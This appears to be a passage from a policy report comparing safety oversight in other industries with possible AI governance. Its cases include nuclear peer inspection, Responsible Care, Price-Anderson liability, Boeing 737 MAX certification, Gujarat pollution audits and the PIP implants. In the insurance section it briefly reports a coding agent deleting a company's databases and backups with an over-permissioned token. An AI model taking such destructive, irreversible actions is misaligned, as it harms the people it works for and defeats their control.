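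Capacity factor is also a poor measure of safety, because a plant can raise it by running when it ought to stop. This happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The NRC had wanted the reactor inspected for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February 2002. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC regularly inspected the plant.

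INPO later called the discovery a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and to investigate any unexplained sign. In 2003 it began special reviews of the systems where such leaks occur. INPO seems better at spreading a lesson than at ensuring that its inspectors find the next fault.

### The case against private ratings

People who live near a reactor cannot see its INPO grade. Members have to keep the reports confidential, and INPO removes a plant's name before it shares lessons with the industry. In 1988 Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release their files so he could find out whether Peach Bottom was fit to reopen. The company appealed, and the state got access only through an agreement in February 1989. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also asked whether inspectors paid by the industry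 can be impartial.

The best argument for secrecy is that operators tell visiting colleagues about their mistakes more readily if no newspaper or opposing lawyer will read the report. Publication would also encourage inspectors to soften their language. A regulator can still read the reports and do its own work. In 1991 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations, and it saw no evidence that the NRC used them to replace its own inspections.

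That reply is weaker today. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If private inspections replace public ones, residents lose information they used to have. A sensible compromise would be to keep the detailed reports private while the NRC inspects as often as before and publishes what it finds.

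### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, and American companies adopted it a few years later. Members promise to follow codes on pollution, accidents and communication with the public. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. The American trade association could expel a member that broke the codes, but in practice it relied on executives to put pressure on one another at meetings.

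King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for a sample of about 1,500 chemical companies, both members and non-members. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and products, then looked at how quickly the plants improved.

Members reduced their pollution, but more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industries struggle to regulate themselves without explicit sanctions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes Lenox as "skeptical" of self-regulation because membership cost little and nobody enforced the rules.

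Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, names three ways in which such a programme can fail. The worst polluters may join to improve their image (adverse selection). Members may reduce their efforts once they have joined (moral hazard). Other companies may stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding). Adverse selection makes the earlier result harder to interpret, because members may have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

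The data also come from before 2002, when the programme had no third-party certification, so they are weak evidence about the stricter version that followed. Reducing pollution is only one of the programme's aims, and the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran reported in 2013 that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants. Peer pressure may work better against accidents, which embarrass the whole industry, than against emissions that few people notice. The 2000 study is still good evidence against trusting a code just because most of an industry has signed it. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found similar collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

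### Conditions for INPO's success

INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It oversaw a few dozen companies, which ran a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites. No company could operate without a federal licence or, in practice, insurance. The companies' chief executives all took part, and they believed one accident could ruin everyone. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate regions, so they could show a visitor their control rooms without losing customers.

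The National Commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies vary more than nuclear companies, guard their technology from competitors and worry that cooperation could bring antitrust claims. It also noted that nuclear companies did not have close ties before 1979, so a serious enough scare can lead an industry to cooperate.

Even the nuclear industry may be losing some of these advantages. Dozens of new companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build small reactors. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though others said they might. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit.

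AI has a few large model developers and many agent builders. The developers could in principle form something like INPO, but they compete for the same customers, and inspectors on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. Agent builders are more like the chemical companies, since they are numerous and varied, and a small one may expect nobody to notice its failures. Neither group is required to hold a licence that a regulator could revoke, as reactor operators are.

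### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines how Americans get compensation after a nuclear accident. It also caps what the industry has to pay, because investors were unwilling to risk unlimited claims. The operator's own insurance pays first, up to $500 million per site. According to the NRC, the owner of a single reactor paid about $1.1 million for this coverage in 2025. If the insurance runs out, the owners of all large reactors share the remaining cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a surcharge of up to 5%.

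NEI (2026), the industry's trade association, counts 94 reactors, which puts the limit at about $16.1 billion. This matches the American Nuclear Society's total. The table works through two hypothetical accidents, one of which exceeds the limit.

| | $4.5 billion in damage | $20 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance of the site | $500 million | $500 million |
| Contribution per reactor | $42.6 million | $165.9 million |
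| Contributions from all 94 reactors | $4 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Damage still without funding | None | $3.9 billion |

The owners can pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of the first accident might wait until the second year for the last of the money. Victims of the second could wait more than six years, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $3.9 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says the second layer has never been used because no accident has exceeded the first layer, including Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $70 million.

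A company with ten reactors would owe $426 million after the first accident, even if all ten were in perfect condition. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this liability made operators each other's insurers and led them to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The incentive exists today, but each reactor's share was only $5 million in 1979, so fear of closure was probably the stronger motive then.

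### Proposals to copy Price-Anderson for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause more damage than a company can pay for. Cristian Trout draws on the same parallel in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposes making developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophes, and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, without victims having to prove negligence. Developers' liability would be capped, nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done.

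This would solve part of the many-hands problem, because victims would know whom to sue without having to work out whether the model, the tools or the settings had failed. But an agent builder that chose careless settings would pay nothing for the worst outcomes, so builders would need other kinds of duties. The scheme would not cover the passport scan in Seoul or most everyday harm from agents.

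Deciding when the insurance applies would also be harder. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind needs. It also argues that private insurance cannot bear the largest losses without government support. A shared second layer would be difficult because there are few leading developers. Six of them would have to promise $2.6 billion each to match what 94 reactors could contribute, and a smaller laboratory might not have the money when a claim arrived.

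### What insurers cover in 2026

No such scheme exists for AI, so companies rely on ordinary business insurance. Until recently, these policies rarely mentioned AI, and insurers often covered it by default. Since January 2026, however, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains. These clauses apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders.

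The clauses are optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. WR Berkley has asked regulators to approve a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. AIG made a similar request but said it had no plans to use the exclusion.

Insurance against cyberattacks has moved the other way, and many insurers now promise to cover security failures caused by AI. Hugging Face might be able to claim for an attack like the one in July, since typical policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) argues that the agent's operator would find it harder to claim. The operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on others, and its professional errors policy generally requires a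 wrongful act by the operator. An insurer could argue that nobody at the company had done anything wrong.

An AI agent can cause a loss without any intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's databases and their backups in nine seconds, using a valid access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a cyber policy may not cover such a loss, because it is written for break-ins. The Dublin consultancy could have the same problem, since it had given its travel agent access to the mailbox. Even a policy that covers the loss may pay little, since a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 that applies to AI.

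Specialist insurers sell policies for these gaps. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a customer's models for weaknesses and checks its risk management against international standards before offering cover. Armilla does not cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re insures both companies that build models and companies that use them. These insurers already act partly as private regulators, since they can demand repairs or refuse a customer. But a company they refuse can still release its agent, while a nuclear operator cannot run its reactor without insurance.

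Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once, because many agents run on the same few models. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Some policies now exclude failures that hit many customers together, so each business bears its own share of the largest losses.

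## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner, like a reactor, cannot operate without a government licence. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the licence, but under delegated certification the manufacturer's own employees do much of the approval work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Before both crashes, flight-control software that had passed through this system repeatedly forced the nose down.

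### Who approves an aircraft

A new airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the rules. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build to that design every time. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. Boeing has an internal unit that does part of this work on the FAA's behalf. Its members, called authorised representatives, examine their colleagues' tests and calculations and decide whether they comply with the rules.

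The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers mainly for their expertise. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a travel blog post. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to a government audit covered by World of Aviation. The workload is also large. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA issued more than 4,000 certificates for modifications to existing designs and more than 10,000 approvals for new parts. Delegation also saves public money, because the manufacturer pays the representatives.

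Boeing and the FAA divided the certification work for the 737 MAX into 93 plans. The FAA first judged 35 of them suitable for delegation and kept 58, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the Transportation Secretary had appointed. Over the next five years, the FAA delegated more of the work as it gained confidence in the design and in Boeing. By the end it had delegated "a high percentage" of approvals, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

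To certify the MAX, Boeing needed only to amend the type certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967, so the FAA examined just the changes and what they affected. Experts told the Special Committee that an entirely new certificate would not have produced a safer aircraft. This is plausible for the software that caused the crashes, because it was one of the changes and the FAA could have examined it under either process.

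### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

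In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces this finding through at least six internal Boeing documents. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing shared the finding with the FAA, airlines or pilots, although at least four authorised representatives knew of it. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

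Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that. If the pilot took ten seconds, the stabiliser would move 2.7 degrees. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no research to support it and cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

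The severity rating of a failure determines how rare it has to be. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, so its probability could be at most one in 10 million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a malfunction by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. The software and its sensor could then fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours and still pass. The foreign and American experts objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design, because FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

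Boeing had financial reasons to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

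### The redesign in 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for certain turns at high speed. On 30 March 2016 two programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

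Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the new version failed, and some of the certification documents still described the old version. The same could easily happen with an AI agent if its builder gives it access to payments or email after someone has assessed it without that access.

Several people could have objected. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. His Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and he did not report them to the FAA. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the House committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had struggled with it.

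The representatives had the FAA's authority but depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When representatives stayed silent, they did not always break a rule. The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

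### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew switched off the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved the aircraft. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing about that step. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

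The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the problem, but the order did not mention MCAS. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA still let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

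The eventual fixes were all technically possible in 2016. Boeing's software now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves pilots enough control to override it. Pilots must also train in a simulator.

### When other countries stop trusting a certificate

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet international minimum standards, so an aircraft can fly from Addis Ababa to Nairobi without a full inspection by Kenyan engineers. For new designs, bilateral agreements let an importing country rely on most of the work done by the manufacturer's home country, check selected points and then issue its own approval. Few countries could examine a whole airliner, and manufacturers want to avoid going through the full process dozens of times.

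The disadvantage is that when one regulator makes a mistake, regulators that rely on its work repeat it. Foreign authorities had relied largely on the FAA's work when they accepted the MAX, and the FAA had relied on Boeing's.

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for doing the same. Canada acted on 13 March, and the FAA followed a few hours later. Each country had kept the power to ban the aircraft from its own airspace, so none had to wait for the FAA, which had the most to lose from admitting an error. Grounding an aircraft takes much less expertise than certifying it, because a regulator can act on two similar crashes before it knows the cause.

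The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. European regulators carried out their own review before doing the same in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed MAX flights in 2023. Mutual acceptance of certification works for aircraft because a regulator can identify a plane by its registration and ground it. A country that wanted to ban one AI agent would first have to identify it in the country's internet traffic.

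### How countries share an investigation

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an international accident happens must open and lead the investigation, though it can delegate the work to another country. The countries where the airline is based and where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each appoint a representative, with technical advisers. These representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage and see the relevant evidence. They can also comment on the draft report. If the lead country rejects a comment, the country that made it can ask the lead country to attach it to the final version.

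Indonesia led the Lion Air investigation, and both the aircraft's registration and the airline were Indonesian. Ethiopia had the same three roles in the Ethiopian Airlines investigation. The United States took part in both as the country of design and manufacture, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, represented it. Boeing could supply engineers as advisers but could not choose the questions, whereas OpenAI chose them for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led an investigation of the Medicare breach and the United States would have joined it.

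The Indonesian report of October 2019 named nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and a missing entry in the maintenance log. Annex 13 investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so the Indonesian investigators could list failures by Boeing, a repair shop and an Indonesian airline together.

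Cooperation between the countries has limits. Ethiopia did not publish its final report until December 2022. The NTSB agreed with the report's findings on MCAS but thought it should have covered the crew's actions more fully. The NTSB also complained that Ethiopia had left out its comments, and published them separately. No international body could force the two sides to agree, but readers could at least compare their accounts.

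Courts and prosecutors decide who pays for the harm. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. About $1.77 billion of this compensated airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the people killed, or about $1.4 million per victim. The families could also sue Boeing. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, paid nothing toward the settlement.

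### Confidential reports

An Annex 13 investigation begins after something has gone wrong. To learn about smaller problems, the United States has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others describe a mistake or hazard to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the report. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because NASA has no power to punish anyone. The FAA also waives its penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Crimes and accidents are exceptions.

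Between the two crashes, pilots used the reporting system to complain about the MAX. In November 2018 one captain called the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient". The report was accurate and came four months before the Ethiopian crash, but nothing changed in time. Someone with the power to ground the aircraft has to act on the warnings a reporting system collects.

Most of the people who knew about MCAS worked at Boeing, where warnings went to managers with a schedule to meet. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 about exhausted quality controls and said he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He got a meeting five weeks later. Pierson testified that he said the military would stop production over such problems, and the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". His warning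 was about production rather than MCAS, but a representative worried about MCAS had the same bosses.

### The 2020 reforms and the door plug

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command, and penalises them for knowingly hiding such systems. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour in critical systems before it delegates their approval. It must also approve each authorised representative and give them FAA advisers they can contact directly, and the act bans managers from interfering with representatives. The act also protects whistleblowers who work for manufacturers and requires large manufacturers to have a formal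 system for managing safety risks.

These rules fit the MCAS case closely, and Boeing would now be legally required to disclose such a redesign. On 5 January 2024, however, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, leaving a hole the size of a door. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and that nobody had recorded the removal. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also criticised the FAA's inspections of the factory.

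The Act deals mainly with design, and this was a production error, so the accident reveals little about how well most of its provisions work. It is more useful for judging whether taking work back from a manufacturer makes aircraft safer, because the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the crashes, and later for the 787.

| Period | Who issued certificates for new 737 MAXs | Who issued them for new 787s |
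|---|---|---|
| Until November 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | FAA | Boeing |
| February 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

An FAA employee had therefore signed the certificate for the aircraft that lost its panel. By the final inspection, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been, so a government inspector could not make up for a record missing from earlier in production.

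The FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day, a clear improvement on 2019. But in February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing managers could still retaliate against authorised representatives, for example through their pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The law had banned this kind of pressure almost five years earlier.

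FAA officials tried to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the accident. According to View from the Wing, the Inspector General found that they had no objective criteria and had based the decision for the 787 on only three inspections. In a later, more careful attempt, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for eight months and found comparable quality problems, FAA (2026) announced. It was sensible to compare inspectors in the same factory over the same months, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching the results. The FAA says the change will free its staff to look for problems earlier in production, the stage at which the bolts went missing.

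Congress has also relaxed one of its own reforms. The Act required a modern cockpit alert system in any airliner the FAA certified after December 2022. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner without one. When the 737-10 missed the deadline, Congress exempted it in return for other safety improvements. Holloway (2026) reported in *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries* that the FAA approved the aircraft in October 2026.

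### Delegation or weak supervision

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed "excessive" delegation for weakening the FAA's oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA was not in this case. The Special Committee called the certification system effective, noting that deaths had fallen from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers between 1996 and 2019. However, those figures cover American airlines, and neither MAX crash involved one.

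The history of MCAS partly supports delegation. Before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's representatives noticed that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. FAA engineers, some of whom had little experience with key parts of the MAX, might have missed these problems. The joint review found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not communicate enough with each other. Its members believe that with complete information, the FAA would probably have required further analysis that exposed the danger.

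The FAA's own staff were not always a reliable safeguard either, so moving every task back to the agency would not have solved the problem. FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. Even when the FAA retested the MAX after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted, according to a staff report of the Senate Commerce Committee.

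Weak supervision therefore seems the better explanation, but delegation contributed to that weakness. The FAA relied largely on what Boeing told it early in the project to decide which parts of the MAX to examine itself. A company that makes a system look routine can thus reduce the chance that anyone outside will check it. More FAA engineers would help only if they also learned about later changes and could hear directly from the representatives who had doubts. The 2020 Act requires both, although Boeing still pays the representatives.

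## Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

Boeing's authorised representatives approved their own employer's aircraft. An outside inspector is more independent than an employee, but in most industries the inspected firm still chooses and pays the inspector, so it can reward leniency. Inspectors may lose a client by reporting a violation and attract others if they are known to overlook them. If the Berlin firm needed a certificate for its travel agent, it could ask three testing companies what they charge and how often their customers fail before choosing one.

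### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, took the state government to court for failing to stop companies from dumping industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered private audits of heavily polluting plants in addition to government inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, a non-profit that funds policy research. Each auditor visited a plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

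Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report. But the average audit price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports and did little with them.

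In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants in the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept the old one.

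| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it has negotiated | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Almost none | Engineering colleges measure 20% of readings again, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

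The bonus did not raise the average cost. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, for an average of 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants in the usual system, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, but only 19% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to between 5% and 6% of readings.

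The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the usual system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

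Only the worst polluters cleaned up, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from accurate audits because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

### What the experiment can and cannot prove

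Because the researchers chose plants at random, the two groups were similar at the start, and the reforms are the most likely cause of later differences. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This is evidence against the explanation that more honest auditors had volunteered for the new system. About 30% of plants filed no audit report, in similar proportions in both groups, so the survey measured emissions whether or not a plant had filed one.

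The researchers introduced the four changes together and had too few plants to test each alone, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Repeat checks would do less if auditors still hoped for the plant to rehire them, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the work. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence of the bonus's effect. However, no random group went without the bonus that year, so something else may have contributed.

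The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, and without that penalty accurate reports might have changed little. Pollution is easy to check twice because there are standard instruments and a legal limit. Two competent testers of an AI agent could honestly find different faults, so it would be hard to pay them for accuracy. California's plan to have the state assign AI evaluators has the same difficulty.

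Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, using software to pick the auditors. As of 2019 it had not adopted the repeat field checks, the part of the package that could catch a false reading, and officials reviewed the reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but continued to let firms certify themselves.

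In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the owner) among an auditor's tasks. If owners can use this clause to pick their own auditors, the old conflict of interest will return.

### The PIP breast implants

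Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap silicone that was not approved for medical use and made the implants more likely to rupture. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) reports that PIP sold nearly half a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported to 64 countries. If each woman received two, about 250,000 women would have been affected, though some reports put the number only in the tens of thousands.

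In the EU, a private organisation called a notified body, rather than a government agency, approves an implant before sale. The manufacturer hires the notified body, which an EU state has authorised to check products against EU law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which had to examine the implant's design file, assess PIP's quality control system and return for regular inspections. Its approval allowed PIP to use the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. The mark also helped PIP sell outside Europe.

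PIP hid the unapproved gel during TÜV's annual inspections. According to the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence, TÜV and its French subcontractor could have discovered the fraud from PIP's accounts. The amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier obviously did not match the number of implants it made. The mismatch would have justified surprise inspections, which the court thought would certainly have exposed the deception. Instead, the scandal broke in 2010 after an inspection by the French medicines agency. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

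French courts faulted TÜV for a lack of care, not for falsifying its findings as the auditors in Gujarat did. The PIP case is therefore weaker evidence than Gujarat that payment corrupts inspectors. But a notified body that competes for customers has little reason to look for problems beyond what the law requires, and the law required little at the time.

### Who compensates the women

PIP no longer exists, so women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008, lost in a German court and again on appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice what duties a notified body has to patients.

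The EU court ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use medical devices (Palmer and Campbell 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). A notified body has no general duty of surveillance, but it must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may break the rules (Wery 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). The court let each country decide whether a notified body that fails in this has to compensate patients, so countries could differ on the same certificate. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* had already contrasted early success in France with a series of German rulings in TÜV's favour.

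French courts also disagreed with one another. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts the first three rulings in the table.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is not liable |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Overturns the 2015 ruling |
| January 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | In TÜV's favour |
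| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV is liable, but many claims fail |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV failed in its duties |
| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | Final compensation for 371 women |

The Cour de cassation (2023) also found a contradiction in a lower court's ruling on TÜV. The lower court had held TÜV's failures responsible for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001 to March 2010, but it had also found that the fraud began only in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. Women who received their implants before that audit may therefore have a weaker claim.

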